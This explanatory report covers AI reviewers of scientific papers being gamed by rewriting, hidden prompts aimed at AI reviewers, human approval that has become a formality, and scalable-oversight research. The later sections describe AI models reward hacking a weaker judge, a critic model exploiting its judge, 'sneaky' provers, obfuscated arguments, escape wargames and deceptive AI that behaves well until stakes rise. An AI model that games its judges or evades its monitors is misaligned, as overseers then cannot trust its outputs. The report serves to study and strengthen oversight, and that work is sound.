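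However, an unrestricted rewrite might also change a paper's scientific content. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) set stricter rules in a test on more than 500 recent preprints. Their system could reframe a paper and rephrase its explanations but could not change the experiments, figures, equations or numerical results. It revised each paper for up to eight rounds, using the AI reviewer's feedback.

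| AI reviewer | Average score before (out of 10) | Average score after | Papers that gained at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

Across the three reviewers, 75.1% of papers gained at least a point, and the average gain was 1.21. On a smaller set of papers, a single rewrite raised scores by only 0.33 points with Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Sonnet 4.5, while the full process of repeated rewrites raised them by 1.53 and 1.02.

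In one case, the AI reviewer criticised a paper for using only two datasets. After a rewrite described the two as complementary, the reviewer listed them as a strength. The paper's score rose from 3 to 6, although its datasets and results had not changed.

But when a paper lacked important experiments, rewriting tended to raise its score only to around 5.0 to 5.5. In 31.6% of rounds, attempts to answer criticisms made the reviewer harsher about the paper's weaknesses. Stronger models than these three were already available by mid-2026, so the gains may be smaller with a current one.

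Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tried three ways of rewriting the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers and changed nothing else. The abstract is about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. For about 38% of the papers, at least one kind of rewriting produced a statistically significant gain in review score. The average gain for those papers was 1.31 points with one AI reviewer and 0.88 with another. The rewriting cost around $1 and took around five minutes per paper.

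The 38% figure is probably a little high. With three tests per paper and a 5% chance of a false positive in each, up to 15% of papers could show a gain by luck. One of the three kinds of rewriting also allowed the abstract to exaggerate, though the most effective kind was supposed to stay faithful to the paper. The method worked less well on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, succeeding for 20% with one reviewer and 5% with the other. Those papers were about twice as long, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the reviewer read.

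Higher scores for better presentation would matter less if AI reviewers reliably noticed bad science. Wang and colleagues describe a test by Dycke and Gurevych in which 391 edits to published papers each broke an essential link between the evidence and a claim. The AI reviewers' scores did not change by a statistically significantly larger amount than they did after harmless edits. AAAI's system did better on errors its developers had inserted, so the result depends on how the reviewer works.

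Some of the higher scores may also be fair. Wang and colleagues point out that when a paper's score rises but its science stays the same, the cause could be manipulation or clearer writing. They cite another system that improves only a paper's presentation, and experts often preferred its versions. But clearer writing can't explain the whole rise, because Yang and colleagues found that ordinary polishing helped much less than changing how a paper framed its contribution.

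Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid. Wang and colleagues say that evidence that any kind of gaming has changed real conference decisions is still limited.

### Why not just reject AI-written papers?

Even a detector of AI text that never made a mistake would not be a good alternative filter for a journal, because a paper's origin is a poor guide to whether it is sound.

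Suppose a journal receives 300 papers that are mostly AI-written, 90 of them sound, and 700 other papers, 420 of them sound. A perfect detector that rejects every AI-written paper would turn away 18% of the sound papers and still let through 57% of the unsound ones. By comparison, Nie and colleagues' triage filter is meant to lose no more than 5% of sound work.

The results of real detectors also depend on how people use them. In an audit of 969 position papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a detector gave 28.2% of them its maximum AI score when it analysed whole papers. When it analysed 100-word passages, the share with high-confidence results fell to 12.7%. Under a rule based on this detector, the choice of setting could have changed the outcome for about 150 papers.

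A detector is more likely to wrongly flag papers by people writing in a second language, because their prose may differ from the text used to build the detector. For example, it might wrongly flag 1% of honest papers by native speakers and 5% of those by other authors. People who are wrongly flagged have no easy way to prove that they wrote the paper themselves.

Many second-language writers also have a legitimate reason to use AI. Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026) quotes Roy Perlis, editor in chief of the journal *JAMA+ AI*, who calls such tools "a game changer" for some authors. In a survey of 5,000 academics that Undark cites, 28% had used AI to edit their papers, while about 8% had used it to write a first draft, translate a paper or summarise other articles. A detector may not be able to tell these uses apart. In another test that Wang and colleagues describe,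 commercial detectors classed some human-written reviews as fully AI-generated when AI had only polished them.

Evasion makes a filter's errors more unfair. Paraphrasing tools can remove the traces that detectors look for while leaving the content much the same. A business that sells fake papers will use these tools, but an honest researcher who writes stiff English has no reason to, so the filter may still flag the researcher's work.

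Editors at *Organization Science* rejected heavily AI-written papers more often, so a detector's score might at first help identify weak papers. But filtering on that score is another example of causal Goodhart, because AI-sounding prose doesn't itself make a paper weak. Once editors start rejecting papers for it, authors can remove it without fixing a weak argument.

### Which defences work?

The journal can keep its criteria secret or change them often. This helps somewhat, because in Li and colleagues' tests, abstracts rewritten for one AI reviewer generally succeeded less often with another. But when they did succeed, the average gain was nearly as large, so different AI reviewers seem to reward many of the same features. A journal could also choose at random from several filters, so that authors would have to satisfy all of them. Secrecy hurts honest authors, who can't tell what to fix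 or how to challenge a bad decision. And whenever the journal changes its filter, it has to test it again on papers already known to be sound.

Random human audits are more promising because an expert doesn't share the filter's weaknesses. They deter gaming only if the chance of getting caught and the penalty are large enough. Suppose passing the filter is worth $500 to the author of a weak paper, editors audit 5% of the papers that pass, and an audit exposes 60% of weak ones. The author has a 3% chance of getting caught, so the penalty has to be about $17,000 to cancel the gain.

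A penalty that large would be unjust for an honest mistake, so a journal should reserve it for things like invented data. For honest authors, the main drawback of the audit itself is delay. Even without penalties, audits are worth doing because they show how well the filter is working.

A journal can also ask for evidence that is hard to fake. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which adding code, logs and records of program runs raised the accuracy of audits from 55% to 82%. A formal proof is better still, because the proof checker Lean will reject a false step however it is worded. Achim warns that evidence people have to read takes up reviewers' time, so a journal should favour evidence that software can check.

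Some honest authors would find these demands hard to meet. A hospital may not be allowed to release patient records, a small laboratory may need weeks to prepare its code for outsiders, and a historian may have no code at all. Working code isn't complete protection either, because it runs as well on invented data as on real data.

A journal can save effort by checking authors with a long record of sound work less closely. This mostly disadvantages new researchers, who have no record yet. It also gives dishonest authors a reason to pay to add a well-known name to their papers. AI reviewers may already favour authors for reasons unrelated to the paper. Controlled studies in the survey found that an author's institution or seniority can affect AI reviews, so it makes sense to remove names before the filter runs.

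Penalties work best when the rule is clear. Baumann and colleagues report that ICML could reject 497 papers for breaking its AI ban because it had a specific test for breaches. But the rewriting that Yang and colleagues tested breaks no current conference rule, and it would be hard to ban without also forbidding authors to improve their introductions.

Requiring the filter to identify a specific error before it rejects a paper, as OSVerify does, may help more. Rewriting the abstract is then less useful, because it doesn't fix a wrong sign in an equation. An author could still make the faulty step vaguer, so the filter should also flag steps it can't follow. Before using any filter, a journal could test it on a set of papers, along with reworded copies and copies that contain a broken argument. A good filter would give the reworded copies about the same score as the originals and the broken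 ones a much lower score.

### Have authors started to adapt?

There is little direct evidence of how authors respond when a journal introduces a filter or changes its rules. Wang and colleagues found few studies that follow a new defence, authors' response to it and the journal's next move. One comparison found that AI-assisted writing grew at similar rates in journals with and without AI policies. The policies might have had little effect, but it's hard to tell without knowing when each journal adopted its policy and what the trend was before.

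A journal could watch for adaptation by having experts rate a random sample of submissions every three months, without seeing the filter's scores. If the filter's average score keeps rising while the experts' ratings stay flat, authors are probably learning to satisfy the filter. The journal would have to start collecting ratings before it announces the filter, so that it has a baseline for comparison.

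## When does human approval become a formality?

Experts can use random audits to check whether authors are gaming a filter and whether reviewers are still reviewing. Approval is nominal when a reviewer gives it without the scrutiny that other people assume took place. The signature looks the same either way, so an outsider has to look for other signs.

### Two hundred items in eight hours

A reviewer who has to approve 200 items in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each if she takes no breaks. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, she can check only 40.

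Suppose 10 of the 200 items contain a serious error, and that a proper check catches 90% of such errors while a 2.4-minute skim catches 20%. On average, the reviewer will catch 1.8 errors if she properly checks 40 items chosen at random, and 2 if she skims all 200. The results are almost the same, but if she checks only 40, everyone can know that nobody has read the other 160, whereas if she skims them all, every item she passes carries her approval.

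The average time per item can mislead, though. If 150 of the items are trivial and take a minute each, the reviewer has 6.6 minutes for each of the others. An outsider should therefore check whether she spends longer on harder items. If she spends the same 20 seconds on a 2-page file and a 60-page file, she hasn't read the long one.

The share of items approved without comment is weak evidence that approval has become a formality, because a careful reviewer may have nothing to add. How often reviewers overrule a machine also means little without knowing how often the machine is wrong. If it is wrong on 5% of 1,000 items and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, they will overrule it 40 times. If they overrule it only 3 times, they are missing nearly all of its errors. But if it is wrong on only 0.4% of the items, 3 is about right. To estimate the machine's error rate, an expert has to recheck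 a sample of items without seeing the machine's answers.

The most direct test is to insert known errors into the work and count how many the reviewers catch, much as airport security software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The test needs many errors to give a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50–70%.

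### 1.2 seconds per claim

The clearest documented case of nominal review comes from health insurance and predates today's AI. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system that the American insurer Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. Software compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for each illness. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Claims that didn't match the list went to Cigna's doctors, who, according to former employees, signed off on the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

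Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes per claim. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims.

Rejecting a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often just paid. PxDx made rejection cheap, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the rejection of his claim for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

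Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx sped up payments for routine screenings and didn't deny anyone care, because the reviews happened after treatment. Cigna (2023) added that the process covered a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. It did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

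Many of the rejections may have been correct under Cigna's policies. But a patient who received a letter signed by a doctor would reasonably assume that a doctor had considered the case.

ProPublica reported that by May 2023, a committee of the House of Representatives had asked Cigna for documents, and the two organisations that accredit health insurers had opened investigations. Several state regulators also said they wanted to look more closely. In 2024, California barred health insurers from letting an AI tool reject care as medically unnecessary. The law reserves that decision for licensed clinicians but doesn't specify how long they must spend on each case.

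Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also noted that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a claim allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

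The court had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so it has not found that Cigna did what they describe. It dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In August 2026, lawyers were still questioning witnesses and the trial was due to start in November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

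### Why experts defer to machines

Even experts who look carefully at a case can make mistakes because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong.

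| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Training in AI may not be enough to keep human approval from becoming a formality. In a 2025 preprint, Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group that received only correct advice.

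Neither study shows how the same doctors would have done without advice. Some of the gap exists because good advice helps, so the figures overstate the harm done by bad advice.

Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning doesn't seem to keep approval from becoming a formality. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies that found explanations ineffective at reducing automation bias.

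Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images for hidden objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A more accurate AI system may therefore be harder to supervise, but it can still be safer. At the experiment's miss rates, volunteers would miss 35 objects in 1,000 images if half contained one, and 3 if 1% did.

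### Do reviewers lose the skill?

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the tool arrived and 22.4% in the three months after.

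This could mean that the doctors had come to rely on the tool. But the study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The doctors also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so they may have been tired. Spotting growths on a screen is also quite different from checking a proof or a bridge design.

There is less evidence about reviewing written work. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, but they note that the survey doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill.

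Losing unaided skill is a particular problem for reviewers because their job is to catch what the machine misses. Future reviewers may never acquire the skill if juniors no longer do the checking, as Catalini and colleagues' model predicts. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that doctoral students first summarise the research alone, then compare their summary with an AI-assisted version and defend the important choices to a supervisor.

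A company could have each junior review 20 items a month before seeing the AI's comments. If each item takes the junior an hour and a senior colleague spends 15 minutes discussing it, the training uses 25 hours of staff time a month for each junior. Planting faults in some of the items helps, because the senior colleague then already knows the right answer. But a competitor that skips the training saves those hours and can hire the trained juniors later. Professional bodies would therefore probably have to require the training, as engineering boards already require years of supervised work.

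### Does Article 14 deal with volume?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 will require organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

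Neither article limits how many decisions one person may approve in a day. A court could rule that 1.2 seconds isn't effective oversight, or that "support" includes enough time, but the text doesn't settle this. Article 14 is strictest about certain biometric identification systems, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it sets no minimum time for either person's check.

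The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that a regulation can guarantee a person the chance to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they need to.

Article 14 also leaves out much of the work that reaches expert reviewers. It covers people who oversee a high-risk AI system, but patent examiners and journal referees who read submissions written with chatbots aren't overseeing the chatbots.

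### Does overload always make review nominal?

Naito's *The Supervision Paradox*, a preprint from March 2026, argues that review becomes a formality once AI output exceeds what people can check. A later paper, *Flow-by-Flow*, builds on this argument and states three conditions for it: people or organisations remain accountable for errors, review capacity grows slowly, and anyone can submit more work. Under these conditions, Naito argues, reviewers who are persistently overloaded will keep approving work without really scrutinising it.

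Some evidence suggests that submissions can surge when a review process is open to anyone. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. That month could be an outlier, and the American patent backlog has been shrinking.

The argument also depends on the institution continuing to make decisions on schedule. An overloaded office can instead let the queue grow or turn work away unread, as many journals do. Review can also become nominal without a surge in work. PxDx's creator said that having doctors review each rejection would mean hiring many more of them, which he considered inefficient. Cigna could have hired them or kept paying the claims. Overload is most dangerous when managers require a decision on everything but won't pay for enough reviewers.

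Experts can verify an AI reviewer's work without repeating every check. If the AI handles 10,000 routine items, they can plant faults to see whether it catches them and check a few hundred items themselves, as factory inspectors do with large batches. This partly answers Naito, who doubts that AI can relieve reviewers because people would then have to verify its checks. But a sample would probably miss the rare, disastrous errors that concern Naito most.

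Naito also gives an example in which AI triples the number of applications to a regulator while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. That is right, but the public might also get about three times as many useful products. Whether people are worse off depends on how much good and harm each product does.

Naito proposes capping the time reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week for a whole office, and carrying over unfinished work. A formula based on countable features estimates the work each submission will take. In one version, a patent application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. An application with ten times the usual claims but very few pages and references scores 10, because below-average features don't lower the score. Submitters who exceed a set score or number of submissions have to wait longer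 rather than pay a fee, so that rich companies can't just pay to exceed the limits.

The cap protects the quality of review but not its speed, since the queue still grows if too much work gets in. In Naito's simulations, the whole design delays overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening supervision. The simulations use assumed numbers, and the advantage mostly disappears if the score stops working within about six years. Still, a queue is better than review that has become a formality without anyone noticing, because people can see the queue and argue about what to do.

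### Who should answer for the pace?

Workload limits have worked as a legal rule for decades in at least one field. US laboratory rules let a technician examine at most 100 slides a day for signs of cancer, over no less than eight hours. That allows 4.8 minutes per slide, twice as long as the reviewer with 200 items has. A slide counts as half if the technician looks only at the spots that an approved machine has picked out, so the technician can examine 200 of these a day, at 2.4 minutes each. That may be enough time for a narrow task like this but not for a whole engineering report.

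A limit on the number of items works only when the items are similar. For papers or designs, a limit on hours makes more sense, along with a minimum time for each kind of work. Limits on applicants can also face legal challenges. In 2007, the US patent office adopted a rule allowing 25 claims per application without further justification, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

Planted faults can show whether a limit on review pace is right. Adding 4 of them to every 200 items takes only about 2% of reviewers' time. If reviewers catch 80% of the faults on days with 40 items and 30% on days with 200, the pace is probably the cause. Someone has to remove every planted fault before the work goes out, and vary the faults so that reviewers don't just learn to spot the usual ones.

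Reviewers also need the right to refuse approval. A licensed engineer can decline to seal a drawing, but an employee with a quota may lose a bonus or a job for refusing. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A reviewer should be able to mark an item "not reviewed" without penalty. The manager would then have to wait, find more reviewers or release the item under the manager's own name.

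This right won't be worth much unless the people who set the pace are liable for the results. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame without real control. Individual appeals put little pressure on a company. Suppose an insurer wrongly rejects 30,000 claims worth $200 each, or $6 million in total. If 5% of those patients appeal and all win, the insurer pays $300,000 and keeps $5.7 million. A class action or a regulator's fine could remove the whole gain.

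Courts would need evidence that the pace caused the errors. Records of how long reviews took and whether reviewers caught deliberately planted faults could provide it. But a company that expects such records to make it lose in court has reason not to keep them. The law would therefore have to require these records wherever human approval is supposed to protect someone, and let courts hold missing records against the company.

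## What if no reviewer can understand the design?

Workload limits and extra reviewers help when experts have too little time, but not if an AI system produces a design that no expert could judge, however much time they had.

If a reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting a certain flaw in each hour of reading, the chance of finding it within ten hours is 97%. But the hourly chance is zero if the flaw depends on chemistry that nobody has worked out, so more hours or more reviewers won't help. Caps and sampling give experts more time per item, so they don't help with designs that no expert can judge.

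Planted faults can help show whether reviewers lack time or understanding. If reviewers catch 30% of the faults in one hour, 80% in ten and 95% in a hundred, they need more time. If they still catch about 30% after a hundred hours, they don't understand the work well enough. However, people can only plant faults that somebody already understands.

Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let weaker judges supervise work by more capable systems. Most of this research concerns training, where the judge's verdict determines whether the AI system is rewarded or penalised, but a reviewer could use the same methods when deciding whether to approve a design.

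### Breaking the work into small claims

A person can check any single step of a million-step calculation, even though nobody can read through the whole thing. Repeatedly splitting the calculation in half leads to single steps after about 20 rounds. AI assistants could do most of the splitting and checking, leaving people to judge a few small claims. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes AI advisers that work together to narrow a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check.

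This method works only if people can judge the parts, and if the whole works whenever the parts do. Even if each verdict is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a design with 1,000 parts has only a 37% chance of getting all its verdicts right.

Parts that are each sound can also fail when combined. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software supplied thrust data in imperial units and another expected metric ones. Someone therefore has to check how the parts fit together, which may be the hardest thing to understand about a design.

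### Letting two AI systems argue

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The judge doesn't have to check every part, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large pull request. One AI system writes the code, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends its code by tracing the calculation. The second then disputes one step that relies on a software library, saying the company runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation. The judge only has to look up which version the company runs.

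Debate works only if an honest debater can find the flaw and the judge can recognise it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that early experiments gave mixed results. Short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about a long text. Later studies found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but not consistently when the debaters and the judge had the same information.

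Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then chose again after reading AI systems' arguments. The team also tested AI judges.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who heard from a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People whose votes were combined and weighted after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
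| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate moved people towards the truth, but guessing would have been right half the time. The percentages in the first row are consistent with a group of 92 people. If the group was that size, the true accuracy after a debate could be from about 47% to 68%. Experts already knew the answers to these questions, so although the experiment shows how debate helps non-experts, it doesn't show what happens when experts don't understand the problem either.

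Debaters can also win through style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative presentation moved the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers had picked debates in which the manipulation swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such manipulation may be smaller.

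The results are more encouraging when debate is used to train an AI system. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without debate, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers.

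The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the team limited it to 150 words. The judge was weaker than the solver, but it could still solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can also build an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

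Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime, when it is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but finding the false claim would mean finding the factor, which is practically impossible. So the opponent has to guess, with a 10% chance of choosing the right range. The debater then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ranges, and the opponent has to guess again. Both debaters know there is a flaw, but the dishonest one will almost certainly win.

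An engineer could face something similar if a simulation shows that a machine-made design occasionally fails, but nobody can find the part responsible.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, called prover-estimator debate, which works as follows:

1. The prover splits its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each one is true, without having to find the flaw.
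3. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is small enough for a person to judge. The prover earns more if it has correctly identified larger errors in the estimates.

In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't identify the false one either, so it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

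The method's drawback is that it also rejects some correct arguments. It accepts only stable ones, meaning that small doubts about the individual claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a few flawed studies won't change the majority. Many proofs and safety arguments are much less stable because they are long chains of reasoning that fail if any link fails.

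The guarantee is also a theorem about idealised players, and nothing ensures that real AI systems would learn to play this way. The estimator may need far more computation than the prover, and in the theorem the amount it needs grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and are now among the paper's authors.

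### Explanations that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train an AI system to write solutions that are easier to check. A team at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*).

The team first trained a small model, the verifier, to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a much larger model to convince the verifier, rewarding it for doing so with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. They added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's next round of training, which made it harder to fool, and then repeated the process.

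People given 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful model's work as this training went on. When the team instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. But that model solved more problems than the one trained to be clear. The researchers call the clearer model's loss of performance a "legibility tax".

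The method assumes that an explanation a small verifier model can check will also make sense to people. That assumption seemed to hold here, but the team also needed problems with known answers, which a new kind of design doesn't have. Training worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the larger model's computing, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak, though they can't rule out poor settings as the cause.

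### How far can the gap grow?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones in four games. It measures the gap in general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. The table shows the estimates for a 400-point gap.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
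|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge would succeed 50% of the time by guessing. The chance of success generally falls as the gap grows.

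These estimates already allow for intermediate overseers. A trusted model can check one that is slightly stronger, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each check has a 90% chance of succeeding, a chain of seven has a 48% chance.

The games are simple, and the researchers told the models to be deceptive rather than finding models that already were. People could often spot the hidden faults in the code easily. The models are also old, so the exact percentages matter less than the decline. Still, a method that works with today's systems could fail with much stronger ones, so reviewers would need to keep testing it.

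### What can people trust without understanding it?

People already rely on things that nobody fully understands. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but researchers didn't work out how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Doctors trusted it because of its track record.

Aspirin's track record was incomplete. In the early 1980s, researchers linked the drug to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children. A track record also covers only conditions similar to those already encountered. Ten years without a flood don't show how a new kind of dam will behave in one, and a deceptive AI system might behave well until the stakes are higher.

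A reversible trial limits the harm from a design that nobody can explain. A city could let AI control the traffic lights at five junctions for a month and return to the old timings if queues grow. This works only if problems show up during the trial and people can undo the change, so it is unsuitable for testing an engineered microbe that can spread.

A formal proof that Lean has checked is trustworthy even if nobody can follow it, but it covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a dam and proves that the water will never rise above the wall. The controller might achieve this by releasing water so fast that it floods a village downstream.

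People can also question an AI system about a design. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim has at most a 30% chance of surviving one round and at most a 0.24% chance of surviving five independent rounds. However, five rounds are no better than one if the person makes the same mistake every time.

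Whichever method they use, people still have to decide what they want the design to do. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends leaving as many checks as possible to machines and saving human effort for decisions, which are much rarer than code changes. That is sensible, but some of those decisions can still be too hard for people to make well. The people near the dam can say they don't want a flood, but they may not think to forbid a slow change in the groundwater that ruins their wells.

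### How much AI research does AI lead?

AI companies may face this problem early, because they use AI systems to build the next ones. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic said Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

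The figure measures only who does the work. A supervisor might understand all of a task that Claude leads, or very little of it, so the increase is better evidence of pressure on reviewers' time than of work beyond their understanding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the constraint at Anthropic.

Human reviewers' time also seems to be short in Anthropic's monitoring. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any moment. One automated system checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. They might fully understand those 50, but they depend on software to choose the right ones.

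Anthropic compiled the 26% figure from its own records, including Slack messages. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its employees.

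In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking both how much work AI does and whether oversight keeps pace with automation. A company could start by choosing 100 tasks that its model led and asking the supervisors to predict what would happen if someone removed a specific component. If their predictions get worse each year, they are losing their understanding of the work, even if they still approve it on time.

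### Do real designs stay understandable in parts?

Sceptics can reply that no one understands all of an airliner or a modern processor either. Engineers divide them into parts with clear connections, because people have to test, repair and replace the parts. An AI system that designs a building out of standard beams has to divide its design in much the same way. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the judge could settle an argument about a huge pull request by checking one version number.

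Reviewers can probably understand most of the designs they see today, but a machine's designs need not be divided into parts the way people's are. In 1996 Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used a program that imitated evolution to configure a chip to distinguish two tones. The circuit worked, but it depended on some parts that had no apparent connection to the output. Large neural networks are a more important exception, because people use them every day but cannot read what the networks have learned.

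Kirchner and colleagues' experiment offers some support for the sceptics. People can understand school mathematics, so the unreadable solutions came from the way the team trained the model, not from the difficulty of the problems. Developers could often choose to make designs readable, at some loss of performance. A company that accepts this loss may fall behind one that doesn't, unless regulators refuse to approve designs that nobody can explain.
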